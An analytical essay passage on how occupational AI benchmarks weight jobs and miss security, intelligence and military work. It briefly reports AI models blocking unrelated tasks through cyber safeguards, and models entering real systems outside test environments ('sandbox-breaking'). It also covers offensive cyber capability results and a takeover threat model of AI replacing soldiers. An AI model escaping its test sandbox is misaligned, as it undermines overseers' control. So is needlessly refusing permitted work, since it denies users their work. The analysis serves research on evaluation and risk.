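GDPval's general limits suggest that the other tasks are similar. Patwardhan and colleagues exclude physical work and any task that requires communication between people, access to personally identifiable information, proprietary software or extensive tacit knowledge. That rules out a detective's interviews, searches for information about people, and fieldwork, and leaves mainly paperwork. A police supervisor's tasks are also reduced mainly to paperwork, because supervising officers is largely communication.

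GDPval tasks also differ from real investigations because they come with their full context, including any files the AI needs, whereas much of an investigator's work is finding out what the relevant facts are. In one experiment, OpenAI cut the prompts to 42 percent of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find particular data in the files and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on these versions and struggled to work out the missing context. But the facts were still somewhere in the files, whereas a detective's files may not contain them.

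OpenAI's list of its experts' past employers includes the Defense Department, the Air Force, the Justice Department, Lockheed Martin and Raytheon. These experts wrote tasks for the 44 civilian occupations, so the list isn't evidence that GDPval tests military work. An Air Force veteran, for example, might have contributed a task for project managers or mechanical engineers.

*Joules-to-GDP* reports separate scores for the two jobs. GLM 5.2, a model with downloadable weights from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched or beat the human expert on three of the five public tasks in each job, or 60 percent. The 95 percent interval for the two jobs together runs from about 21 to 99 percent. Another AI model did the grading. Human experts reviewed 32 of its decisions about GLM 5.2, across all occupations, and agreed with 23.

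In the study, "protective service", the category made up of these two jobs, ranks first of 13 in successes per unit of energy, largely because GLM 5.2 used less energy on its tasks than on any other category's. It ranks in the middle on success rate, so the energy ranking could mislead a hurried reader.

### How much the two jobs count

OpenAI tests the same number of tasks in each occupation, so the two jobs make up 2/44 of the benchmark, or 4.5 percent. An AI could fail every task in both jobs and still score 95.5 percent.

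Workers in the 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year, somewhat over a quarter of all US pay. The two jobs account for $19.4 billion of that, or 0.65 percent, so equal weighting gives them seven times their share of pay. Security analysts, who together earn more than workers in the two jobs combined, get no weight.

*Joules-to-GDP*, published in October 2026, tries a third set of weights, because equal weights reflect how OpenAI designed its sample rather than the size of each job in the economy. In symbols, its weights by sector GDP and employment are:

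$$w_o = \gamma_s \, \frac{L_o}{\sum_{j \in s} L_j}$$

Here *γ* is the sector's share of the nine sectors' combined GDP and *L* is the number of people in an occupation. Sales jobs get 20.2 percent of the total, management gets 19.7 percent and protective service gets 1.59 percent, nearly all of it from the police supervisors. Private detectives get less than 0.1 percent because they share retail's weight with millions of managers.

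| Weighting | The two jobs' weight | Highest score if AI fails both |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for each occupation | 4.5% | 95.5% |
| Sector GDP and employment | 1.6% | 98.4% |
| Total pay | 0.65% | 99.35% |

Under the new weights, unlike before, leaving out soldiers shifts weight from defense to civilian jobs. Government gets 14.9 percent of the total (11.3 percent of GDP divided by the nine sectors' 75.7 percent), and roughly 2.4 percentage points of this come from defense. Because this version of GDPval includes no soldiers, those points go to compliance officers, administrative services managers, social workers, police supervisors and recreation workers. Defense therefore contributes more weight than police supervisors have, but that weight goes to tests of civilian office work.

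Reweighting barely changes the overall result. Based on the study's scores, GLM 5.2 wins or ties on 58.2 percent of tasks when all occupations count equally, and on 58.0 percent when the new weights are applied to its category scores. If it had lost all ten tasks in the two jobs, the results would have been 55.5 percent with equal weights and 57.1 percent with the new weights.

### What a win-or-tie rate measures

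Even for the jobs it covers, GDPval's headline figure measures how often AI's work matches or beats a professional's, not the share of work that AI can do. For the original results, OpenAI took three outputs from each model on each public task and had three people grade each output, giving nine comparisons per model on each task.

The tasks sample a fairly small part of a job. By OpenAI's count, the public set touches 208 of the 1,470 O\*NET tasks in these occupations, or 14 percent. A model that won every comparison would have shown that it could produce good work on the sampled assignments. It might do as well on the other 86 percent, but these include the phone calls, meetings and physical work that OpenAI deliberately left out.

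The rate can also make AI look worse than it is. OpenAI asked other experts to review the cases that GPT-5 had lost, and their most common verdict was that its work was acceptable but not as good as the human's. A model could therefore lose every comparison and still produce work that an employer would use. About 29 percent of the verdicts were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3 percent that were "catastrophic". The headline rate counts all these losses alike, so a clumsy layout lowers the score as much as dangerous advice does. This is a serious gap for police or security work, where one wrong accusation may do more harm than many untidy reports.

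Win rates also depend on whether the human experts use AI. *Joules-to-GDP* compared GLM 5.2 with experts working alone and with experts who had used AI. Under the study's GDP-based weights, the model matched or beat the experts who had used AI about half as often as those working alone. As professionals adopt AI, a win rate against current professionals could fall even while the models improve.

#### The latest scores

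Scores have risen quickly since September 2025, when the best model won or tied just under half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in 2026, reached 83 percent. A model could soon reach 90 percent, and it could do so without matching a professional on any police or investigation task.

More recent results come as Elo ratings, which compare models only with one another. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis had Claude Opus 4.8 first with 1890 points and GPT-5.5 second with 1769. On the standard chess scale, a gap of *D* points means that the higher-rated side should win with this probability:

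$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

With a gap of 121 points, graders should prefer Opus 4.8's work about two times in three.

By July Artificial Analysis had moved to a second version, GDPval-AA v2, on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored about the same as Claude Fable 5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 now leads with fewer points than Opus 4.8 had in June, probably because the version changed rather than because the models got worse.

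OpenAI said in 2025 that it planned to add occupations, industries and more interactive tasks. The paper that Patwardhan and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, still covers 44 occupations, and *Joules-to-GDP* used the original 220 public tasks that October. Adding a few more occupations from each sector might not bring in security analysts, because other large, well-paid occupations in professional services rank ahead of them.

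### Other occupational benchmarks

The broadest alternative is EconEvals. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) presents it as covering all 1,016 occupations in O\*NET, but 93 of these have no tasks to build questions from, which leaves 923. The 93 are the 19 military-specific occupations and 74 civilian catch-all categories.

The paper's own figures also support this. In one comparison, Wan and colleagues use 857 occupations and call them 93 percent of those in O\*NET. That is correct if the total is 923, but if the total is 1,016, the share is 84 percent. The total they used therefore seems to have already excluded the military jobs.

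For civilian security jobs, EconEvals probably has test questions that GDPval lacks, covering security analysts, penetration testers and the police side of intelligence analysis. Wan and colleagues started from 4.5 million real chatbot conversations, but found at least 50 usable requests for only 143 of O\*NET's 2,087 detailed work activities. To fill the gap, they had GPT-5-mini play a worker in each occupation and write a request that would save time on a given task. A stronger model then checked that the request suited the job and contained everything needed to answer it.

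Wan and colleagues report results for 226 benchmarks, of which 183 cover work activities that many jobs can share and 43 each cover a single occupation. Those 43 are the occupations in GDPval, except for one that the current O\*NET doesn't list. The published results therefore include scores for police supervisors and private detectives, which GDPval already covers, but no score for security analysts as an occupation.

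The scores also mean something different, because a language model compares each answer with one from o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, and no human professional takes part. An AI that beat o3-mini on ninety percent of a penetration tester's questions would show progress since then, but it could do so by writing better advice about hacking without being able to break into a system. Wan and colleagues test only chatbots that answer in text, and they acknowledge that GDPval's tasks are higher quality and better test AI that uses tools.

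However, their method is much cheaper than GDPval's. They estimate that the questions for 43 occupations cost less than $1,000 to produce, while GDPval's tasks cost at least $500,000, though they have only low to medium confidence in the larger figure. For the same occupations, their scores and GDPval's have an average rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 would mean that both rank the models in the same order. That is high enough for the questions to be useful for a first look at a job missing from existing benchmarks. But the correlation was measured on office occupations, and may not hold for work that depends on secret sources or on an opponent who fights back.

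*The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) tests whether AI can use software tools to do O\*NET tasks. It connects models to 416 MCP servers, which are programs that let a model operate outside services such as databases or calendars. Using tools is closer to a security analyst's work than answering questions is. The tasks come from O\*NET, so this index also has nothing specific to the military.

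*JobBench* (2026) instead selects occupations that combine a strong wish to delegate with high economic exposure. It draws on a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated each of their O\*NET duties by whether they would like an AI agent to take it over. Its 130 tasks cover 35 occupations and are meant to steer developers towards work that people want to hand over. This makes them a biased sample for a task-share measure. For example, if detectives enjoy interviewing suspects and hate filing reports, a benchmark built this way will test report filing rather than interviewing.

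*JobBench* also reports that 95.4 percent of its grading criteria were met in at least one run, counting runs of different agents together. This shows that nearly all the criteria are achievable, not that any single agent met that many.

Two other well-known benchmarks leave out the security group more plainly. The first version of APEX, from the recruiting company Mercor, covers investment banking, management consulting, law and primary medical care. Its successor, APEX-Agents, gives AI longer assignments in banking, consulting and corporate law. An AI could score 100 percent on either without being asked about network security. Mercor names the professions it covers, so a careful reader is unlikely to mistake the score for the share of all work that AI can do.

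The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring a share of work, because it tests whether AI can complete whole freelance projects well enough for a client to accept them. But it covers the online freelance market, where design, video and similar projects are common. Some companies hire freelancers to test their security, but armies and intelligence agencies don't recruit soldiers or spies that way, so even a perfect score would leave most of the security group untested.

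Researchers like testing AI on computer work, so benchmarks might cover at least computer security well. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) sorted the examples in many agent benchmarks into O\*NET-based categories and compared them with employment. Citing that study, Wan and colleagues report that 39.7 percent of benchmarking effort goes to topics like math and coding, whose related occupations have 3.5 percent of US jobs. Management and legal work get much less attention than their share of jobs would justify.

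Those figures are for broad fields, which can hide the same gap as broad occupation codes. GDPval's only occupation in the computer and mathematical group is software developers, so a high score for "computer work" may be based entirely on writing programs, with no test of defending them or breaking into them.

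## Judging what a high reading says about untested abilities

It is mathematically possible for an AI to score 90 percent on paid work as a whole and fail at everything the security group does. Real AI systems may never show this gap, because abilities tend to improve together. The 2026 evidence from computer security supports this fairly well, since the models that led on office work could also find software flaws and break through small networks. There is much less evidence either way for intelligence analysis and military planning.

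### Skills that ordinary and security jobs share

An AI that learns a civilian skill may also learn part of its security, intelligence or military counterpart without further training. A programmer who works out why software crashes does much of what an attacker does to find a way in. Intelligence analysts, like market researchers, collect scattered reports and decide which to believe. A staff officer who plans a troop movement has some of the same problems as a logistics manager.

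Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model that Anthropic released in July 2026, provides the clearest evidence that this happens. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic did not deliberately train it on cybersecurity tasks and thinks its skill at them probably comes from general improvement. Anthropic compared it with its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and with Mythos 5, which only vetted organizations can use. In this table, an exploit is a working attack that uses a software flaw.

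| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in open-source software (share of targets) | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Writing full exploits for Firefox (share of trials) | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Writing full exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine (number) | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Completing multi-stage attacks (average over nine scenarios) | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 found flaws almost as often as Mythos 5 but was well behind at exploiting them. This fits the idea that skills carry over best to tasks that closely resemble those in ordinary jobs, since programmers look for bugs every day but almost never turn one into an attack. Even so, Opus 5 wrote 131 full Firefox exploits in 250 trials, compared with 22 for its predecessor.

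It is less clear where the skill came from. Opus 5's training data include public web pages, many of which explain how attacks work. The model may have learned hacking partly from those pages, and an AI couldn't learn secret work from public sources.

Skill at programming doesn't always bring unusual skill at security. Meta designed its Code World Model for programming, but the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) puts its security results level with or below those of other open models. Specialized training can also raise security skills separately from general ability. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a small model, trained for security work, that competes with much larger models on security tests.

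### How closely scores move together

Epoch AI, a research institute, measured the link between abilities more broadly by comparing many models' scores on many tests. It calculated rank correlations between pairs of tests, which are 1 if both tests put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as two math tests, and 0.68 for tests in different categories.

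If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.68 means that whichever of two models scores higher on one test will also score higher on the other about three times in four. The categories were math, coding, reasoning and "other", so the figure is only indirect evidence about security.

Other studies look for a sort of general ability score for each model, a single number that explains as much of the variation in results as possible. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) did this for 19 models, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) did it for 156. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, which covered 591 models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses the largest set of tests.

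| Study | Number of tests | Variation explained by one number |
|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 10 | 75% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 12 | 66% |
| Epoch AI | Up to 39 | About 50% |

The share falls as the number of tests rises, and part of the reason is arithmetic. If every pair of *K* tests has the same correlation *ρ*, the best single number explains this share of the variation:

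$$\text{share} = \frac{1 + (K-1)\,\rho}{K}$$

Five uncorrelated tests would still give a share of 20 percent. By this formula, Krakauer's 90 percent corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.88, and Epoch AI's 50 percent to about 0.49 if it used all 39 tests. The comparison is rough because the studies cover different models and use different methods. But it suggests that scores correlate less strongly as the tests become more varied, which is a reason for caution about abilities as unusual as spying.

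Comparing models released over several years also inflates these figures, because newer models are better at almost everything, which makes tests look related. Krakauer therefore also looked at shorter periods, using four tests. One number explained 92 percent of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64 percent among four models released from September 2024 onward. With so few later models, the drop could be chance. Krakauer also found a correlation of just 0.04 between a coding test and a hard test of general knowledge.

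A high reading on a task-share measure might tell us about untested abilities as long as they improve over the same years as the tested ones, whatever the cause. By the time AI can do 90 percent of ordinary work, it will probably be better at security work too. But correlations between abilities show how models rank, not how good they are. Opus 4.8 led Artificial Analysis' version of GDPval in June 2026, yet it wrote full Firefox exploits in fewer than 9 percent of trials.

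The ranking of models can differ too. In July, Opus 5 ranked first on the same firm's newer version, ahead of Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5. But on Firefox exploits, Opus 5 was 36 percentage points behind Mythos 5.

### Why untested abilities might lag

Epoch AI offers two explanations for why benchmark scores move together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at everything, so training it on ordinary work would also make it better at hacking and spying. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them and developers train for each one. Scores would look much the same in both worlds, but a contingent world would leave gaps in untested abilities wherever developers had no customers or no data.

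Epoch AI found slight evidence for the contingent world. After it removed general ability from the scores, the next strongest pattern separated Claude models from OpenAI's. The Claude models were relatively good at working independently with software and relatively weak at advanced math and vision, which matches what Anthropic was trying to build. But the pattern was only borderline significant, and Opus 5's skill at hacking, which it wasn't trained for, is evidence for the deep world. The truth is probably somewhere in between and may differ from one security job to another.

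Hacking is the easiest of these jobs to train a model for, because developers can have it practice on open-source software and a computer can check whether an exploit works. An AI company normally can't train its models on an intelligence agency's intercepted messages, and the agency may never learn whether some of its old assessments were right. An agency could train its own model on its files, but a public task-share measure probably wouldn't include that model.

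Some analysts also interpret satellite images. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, models did worse on three psychological tests when the material came as images instead of text, but people generally did not. Scores on one visual reasoning test had a correlation of only 0.09 with the models' average scores on standard benchmarks. The study covered just ten models, including GPT-5, and newer models are better with images. Still, it shows that scores on an unusual test can be almost unrelated to general ability.

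#### Opponents and physical work

Most office tasks don't involve an opponent who is trying to make the worker fail. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tried an early version of Opus 5 on three simulated networks. Anthropic published the results:

- **A company network with weak security:** Opus 5 completed the attack in 8 of 10 attempts.
- **A similar network with basic defenses, such as antivirus software:** Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, further than any earlier model, but no model has completed this attack.
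- **An industrial control system:** Opus 5 did not complete the attack. Only Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, has done so, in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI concluded that Opus 5 can attack small, weakly protected company networks once it is inside. AISI tested the model on simulated networks that nobody was defending and gave it a starting point inside them. A security team that noticed the intrusion and cut off the affected computers would make the attack harder.

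The multi-stage scenarios in the first table are more realistic because they include defensive monitoring that responds to the attack and simulated employees who vary in how careful they are. Even Mythos 5 completed fewer than half of these scenarios.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) similarly concludes from a set of 50 hacking challenges that success on isolated challenges is necessary but not sufficient evidence of real-world ability. The challenges don't test whether a model can keep its access over time or attack well-protected real targets.

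Physical work is a simpler gap. A model that produces only text cannot meet an informant in person, no matter how much of the economy's desk work it can do.

### What a product will do and what its model can do

An AI company can also withhold an ability its model has. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two versions of the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organizations that do beneficial work in those fields can apply to use Mythos 5.2.

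The difference matters most for attack tasks. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocks penetration testing and exploit writing, and the older Opus 4.8 responds instead. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 percent of the flaws in a test of 1,829 that were already public. A penetration tester who used only Fable might reasonably conclude that AI is little help with break-ins, while a colleague with access to Mythos would conclude the opposite.

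Anthropic measured the effect of the safeguards on an earlier pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. When Fable 5 blocked requests without passing them to the older model, it made no progress on the company's hacking tests. But more than 95 percent of Fable 5 sessions never triggered the safeguards, and in those it performed about as well as Mythos 5.

A researcher who tested both versions on every civilian job would therefore find little difference outside security and biology. The attack tasks weigh so little that losing them would lower a pay-weighted reading by only a fraction of a percentage point.

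False alarms could lower the reading by a similar amount. The blogger paddo (2026) notes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. Cyber safeguards caused the gap by interfering with tasks unrelated to security. Software developers earn 2.3 percent of all pay, so if all their work suffered equally, the reading would fall by about 0.12 percentage points, half of what it would lose if AI could do none of information security analysts' work.

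Anthropic later made Fable's safeguards more selective. Pogorelec reports that in early testing Fable 5.2 had about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1. Having fewer blocks could raise a product's score even if the underlying model had gained no new abilities.

#### Which version a score describes

Laboratories often turn safeguards off for hacking tests to find out the most a model can do. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cautions that the results don't describe closed models as customers ordinarily get them. Opus 5's system card includes both kinds of scores, since Anthropic turned off the production safeguards for its hacking tests but left them on for a test of legal work. A task-share measure that used both scores would combine what the model can do in one occupation with what the product will do in another.

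Whether to assess the product or the underlying model depends on the question. An employer who wants to know how much work a subscription will save should look at the product. Anyone asking whether AI could threaten a country's networks should look at the model, because its full abilities are available to the developer, anyone the developer trusts with them, and anyone who steals the model.

Other people may soon have the same ability. The AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight model it had tested, GLM-5.2, trailed the most capable closed models by four to seven months in cyber ability. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the safeguards a company applies to its own service. Some of these models also have weak built-in safeguards. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, the safeguards in Kimi K3, another open-weight model, did not prevent it from attempting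 offensive operations.

### When a low reading hides an ability

A low reading can mislead in the opposite direction, by suggesting that AI is still far from being able to do security work. Opus 5's results from July 2026 show how this could happen:

| Test | Opus 5's result |
|---|---|
| Attack on a weakly protected company network | 8 of 10 attempts |
| Full Firefox exploits | 52.4% of trials |
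| AutomationBench, a test of business workflows | 26.0% of tasks |
| Legal Agent Benchmark | 23.6% of tasks |

AutomationBench tests whether a model can complete workflows in a simulated company, in areas such as sales, finance and human resources. A task-share measure based on that benchmark's scores would read about 26 percent for a model that can already attack small company networks.

These results don't prove that Opus 5 is better at hacking than at office work, because each test's designers chose how hard to make it. Readings also depend on the rules for passing. On the legal benchmark, Opus 5 met 93.7 percent of the grading criteria, but a task counted as a success only if the model met every one. The same work could therefore produce a reading of 94 percent or 24 percent, depending on whether one counts criteria or whole tasks. Neither figure would have predicted its results on the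 simulated networks.

In *Joules-to-GDP*, GLM 5.2 matched or beat human professionals on about 58 percent of GDPval tasks, which could make it look like a middling worker. But AISI found that on narrow cyber tasks it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026.

The gap can be even wider for a model trained for one field. Epoch AI warns that highly specialized models may score low on its general capability index while being very capable in their own field. A government could build such a model for hacking or interpreting radar signals without changing any economy-wide measure much.

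#### Cyber ability and business adoption

The AI Security Institute (AISI) also estimates cyber time horizons, which measure AI's ability by the length of the tasks it can do. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time on cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. AISI limited how much text a model could process on each task, so the estimate understates what the best models can do.

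In November 2025, AISI estimated this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports. At that rate, the horizon would grow nearly sixfold in a year, compared with less than threefold at the earlier rate. Two models released that spring, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than even the faster trend predicted.

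Direct tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI) showed the same jump. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* described a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete one of these simulations, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI took this as a sign that the gains were not limited to one company's models.

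Measures of business use could not have shown this. Massenkoff and McCrory's data on work done with Claude end in November 2025, about five months before AISI tested Mythos Preview. Newer data would not fully solve the problem. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a limited group of organizations, and a model that few businesses can use will barely affect adoption figures, however good it is at hacking.

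A bank may also spend a year checking a tool before its staff can use it, while a criminal needs no approval. Adoption is therefore a particularly poor guide to abilities useful for attacking people.

Some of the evidence of ability in 2026 came by accident, when AI models entered real systems outside the test environment during security tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. These events show that AI's hacking skills work outside simulations, but not how well they would work against a government network with an alert security team.

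### Tests of intelligence analysis and military planning

Computer security has many more public tests than the rest of the security group. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) catalogs more than two dozen evaluations. One of them, CTIBench, touches on intelligence analysis because it has multiple-choice questions about cyber threat intelligence (information about attackers and their methods). Knowing the answers would help an analyst, but an analyst judging whether a foreign army is about to invade has to work from incomplete and sometimes deliberately false reports, without a list of possible answers.

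Laboratories' own reports cover these abilities just as unevenly. Opus 5's system card has six sections on tests of cyber ability and none devoted to intelligence analysis or military planning. The closest is probably a test of whether the model could run a harmful influence campaign, as some intelligence services do. Anthropic found that a version of Opus 5 without safeguards was well below the level needed to run one on its own. The model that led the office-work rankings was therefore weak at an ability close to intelligence work.

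Some ordinary tests overlap with an intelligence analyst's job. In the legal benchmark, the model has to search a collection of emails, files and templates for what matters to the client. It usually fails by getting most things right but missing something, which could be serious in intelligence work. For example, an assessment that correctly summarizes 50 reports but overlooks the one about troops moving to the border would be a bad one. The overlap is only partial, because the legal documents are a fixed collection and an analyst may need to ask for new information.

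Public tests of intelligence and military work are scarce partly because the work is hard to grade. Software can check in seconds whether an exploit works, but an intelligence assessment may take years to prove right or wrong, and a good military plan can fail because of bad weather. Test designers could have experts grade the work, as OpenAI did for GDPval, but experts may favor plans that resemble their own.

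Governments may have better tests that they don't publish, so the lack of public results is not evidence that AI is bad at this work. But without those results, outsiders have to rely more on general correlations. A 90 percent reading on ordinary work would make it very likely that AI had the skills that ordinary work also uses, such as summarizing reports and scheduling supplies. It would be much weaker evidence that AI could detect a deception or outwit an enemy commander.

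### Doing the tasks and holding the power

An AI that could do every task on a detective's list still could not lawfully arrest anyone. The power to arrest comes from the law, and from colleagues and courts that treat the arrest as valid. An NSA analyst depends on the agency's interception systems, which analytical skill cannot replace. Task lists leave out this authority and these systems because the employer provides them.

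Tests usually give AI the access it needs to do the work. AISI gave Opus 5 a starting point inside each network, and GDPval gives models the files they need. A perfect score would show that AI can do the work once it has access, but getting access may be the hardest part.

The owner of an AI system can also take access away. In 2026, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and later restored it. The models were just as capable during the suspension, but customers couldn't use them.

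Hacking is a partial exception, because a successful attack gains access that nobody granted. An AI good enough at hacking might read an agency's files or shut down its computers without legal authority, but stolen files would not make soldiers follow its orders.

The argument that AI able to do all paid work could take power from states therefore also depends on either people putting AI in the jobs that keep a state in power or AI taking control of those jobs. Soldiers and officials can refuse orders, which limits what leaders can do. If a government replaced most of its soldiers and analysts with AI, whoever controlled the AI could use force without needing thousands of people to cooperate.

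A government could also put AI in charge of a job before the AI can do it well. For example, it could let AI choose military targets while a task-share measure still read 30 percent. The AI might be bad at choosing them, and the army would still act on its mistakes.

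## Changing the measure so that these abilities show

The easiest way to make a gap in security, intelligence or military work visible is to publish what the measure covers next to its result. Changing the weights or how the measure combines scores also takes little work, but it changes what the result means. Testing the abilities directly and reporting those results separately takes the most work, and AI companies already do this for hacking.

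### Reporting coverage beside the reading

Suppose an invented measure reads 92 percent. It weights US jobs by pay and scores AI by how often graders rate its work at least as good as a professional's. A coverage statement for it could look like this:

| Question | Answer for the invented measure |
|---|---|
| Whom does the frame include? | Civilian employees counted by OEWS |
| Whom does it exclude? | Everyone in uniform, the self-employed and, almost certainly, CIA and NSA staff |
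| How much of the weight has estimated scores? | 6 percent, including "computer occupations, all other" |
| How much does the security group weigh? | At most 0.83 percent |
| How much of that did anyone test? | 0.34 percent (security analysts and detectives), on written work only |
| Did anyone test break-ins, spying or combat? | No |
| Which version of the AI did they test? | The public product, with its safeguards on |
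| What is the range if untested work could score anything from 0 to 1? | 85.6 to 92.6 percent, with active-duty military included |

The builders had no test results for 6 percent of pay, so they gave those jobs estimated scores, which averaged 0.92. Adding active-duty personnel at their share of pay and allowances brings the untested share, *u*, to 6.9 percent. If *m* is what the tested jobs contribute, the true reading *r* must satisfy

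$$m \le r \le m + u, \qquad m = 0.931 \times 0.92 = 0.856$$

Most of this range's width comes from civilian jobs with estimated scores, and soldiers add only about one percentage point. Security analysts and detectives also count as tested in it, although the tests covered only their paperwork. A reader interested in security would learn more from the row on break-ins.

The measure's builders already have nearly all the information needed for a coverage statement, so writing one should take days. The statement can still fail if journalists repeat the 92 percent and leave out the table. Putting the limits in the claim itself would help, as in "92 percent of civilian work by pay, with no test of hacking, spying or combat."

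A coverage statement also doesn't fill any of the gaps. Somebody would still have to describe and test the missing work, perhaps starting with surveys of service members like the one SCSP did of Army officers. Paperwork tasks would be fairly cheap to add. Wan and colleagues' rough estimate for GDPval works out to at least about $12,000 per occupation. Realistic tests of spying or combat planning would probably cost far more.

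### Raising the weights

A reading of 90 percent guarantees nothing about a job that weighs 10 percent or less, and security analysts weigh 0.23 percent. Suppose the builders multiply the analysts' pay by *k*, leave everyone else's alone and rescale the weights to add up to one. If *d* is the analysts' original weight, they need

$$\frac{k\,d}{k\,d + (1-d)} > 0.10 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad k > \frac{1-d}{9\,d} = \frac{0.99767}{9 \times 0.00233} \approx 48$$

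The measure would then count each analyst as earning about $6.3 million a year. Even so, a 90 percent reading would guarantee only that AI scored above zero on the analysts' work. To guarantee a score of 0.5, the analysts would need 20 percent of the weight, which means multiplying their pay by 107.

Giving a job more than 10 percent of the total weight can't work for many jobs at once, because no more than nine can each have that much. Covering computer security, intelligence, criminal investigation and the armed forces in this way would take more than 40 percent of the total. AI could still do well on computer security by defending networks while being unable to attack them, unless attack and defense had separate weights.

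The main objection to giving these jobs more weight is that the overall score no longer describes the economy. Suppose an AI scores 0.20 on security analysts' work and 0.92 on everything else. With ordinary pay weights, its overall score is 91.8 percent, which an economist can interpret as a share of the wage bill. If the analysts' work is given a weight of 10 percent, the score is 84.8 percent, which is not a share of anything and still doesn't show where the AI is weak.

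Extra weight also increases the effect of a bad test on the overall score. If the analysts' score comes from writing security policies, a tenth of the overall score now depends on how well AI writes policies. Nobody can determine from market prices or head counts whether the right weight is 10 percent or 30, so whoever chooses the weight also partly determines when AI passes 90 percent.

### Combining the scores differently

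The builders could instead keep the pay weights and replace the ordinary average. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticizes that average because an exceptional score in one area can hide a complete lack of ability in another. Two common alternatives give low scores more influence:

$$\text{geometric mean} = \prod_i s_i^{\,w_i} \qquad\qquad \text{harmonic mean} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i / s_i}$$

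The table gives results for an AI that scores 0.20 on security work and 0.92 on everything else. The first column of results weights security work at 2 percent, and the second weights it at the security analysts' actual share of pay.

| Way of combining | Security work weighs 2% | Security work weighs 0.23% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 90.6% | 91.8% |
| Weighted geometric mean | 89.2% | 91.7% |
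| Weighted harmonic mean | 85.8% | 91.2% |
| Minimum | 20% | 20% |

Only the minimum shows the gap clearly, because it ignores the weights. In the other three measures, a small enough weight can hide almost any weakness.

The geometric mean has an unhelpful exception at zero. Suppose the group has a weight of 2 percent and AI fails all 50 of its test tasks. The geometric mean is then zero, whatever AI can do elsewhere. If AI passes one task by luck, the group's score becomes 0.02 and the geometric mean jumps to 85 percent.

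The minimum is fragile because one badly measured score decides the result. For example, an AI might succeed at 92 percent of tasks in each of 44 occupations. If the test has five tasks per occupation, there is a 91 percent probability that the AI fails at least two of the five in some occupation by chance alone, which would put the minimum at 60 percent or lower. Adding occupations without adding tasks to each will tend to lower the minimum further.

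A passing mark for each ability is less fragile. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes that an AI reach a given level only if it passes a threshold in every family of abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI applies a similar rule to occupations. If the AI above had to pass three tasks out of five in each occupation, it would wrongly fail in at least one occupation about 18 percent of the time. Requiring 12 out of 20 would almost eliminate these failures, but the test would need four times as many tasks.

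A passing mark doesn't solve the problem of jobs that nobody has tested. If the builders leave those jobs out, the measure hides the gap again. If they count them as failures, no AI can pass until someone tests soldiers' and spies' work. That rule is defensible for a claim that AI can do *all* work, but until then the measure is useless for tracking progress.

### Reporting dangerous abilities separately

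AI companies already assess hacking separately, starting from possible harms rather than a list of jobs. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, explains that the work typically begins with the worst outcomes, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria for tracking an ability. There must be a plausible route from the ability to harm, and tests must be able to measure the ability. The harm must also be severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. "Severe" means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. None of the criteria mentions employment. The framework has two thresholds for cybersecurity:

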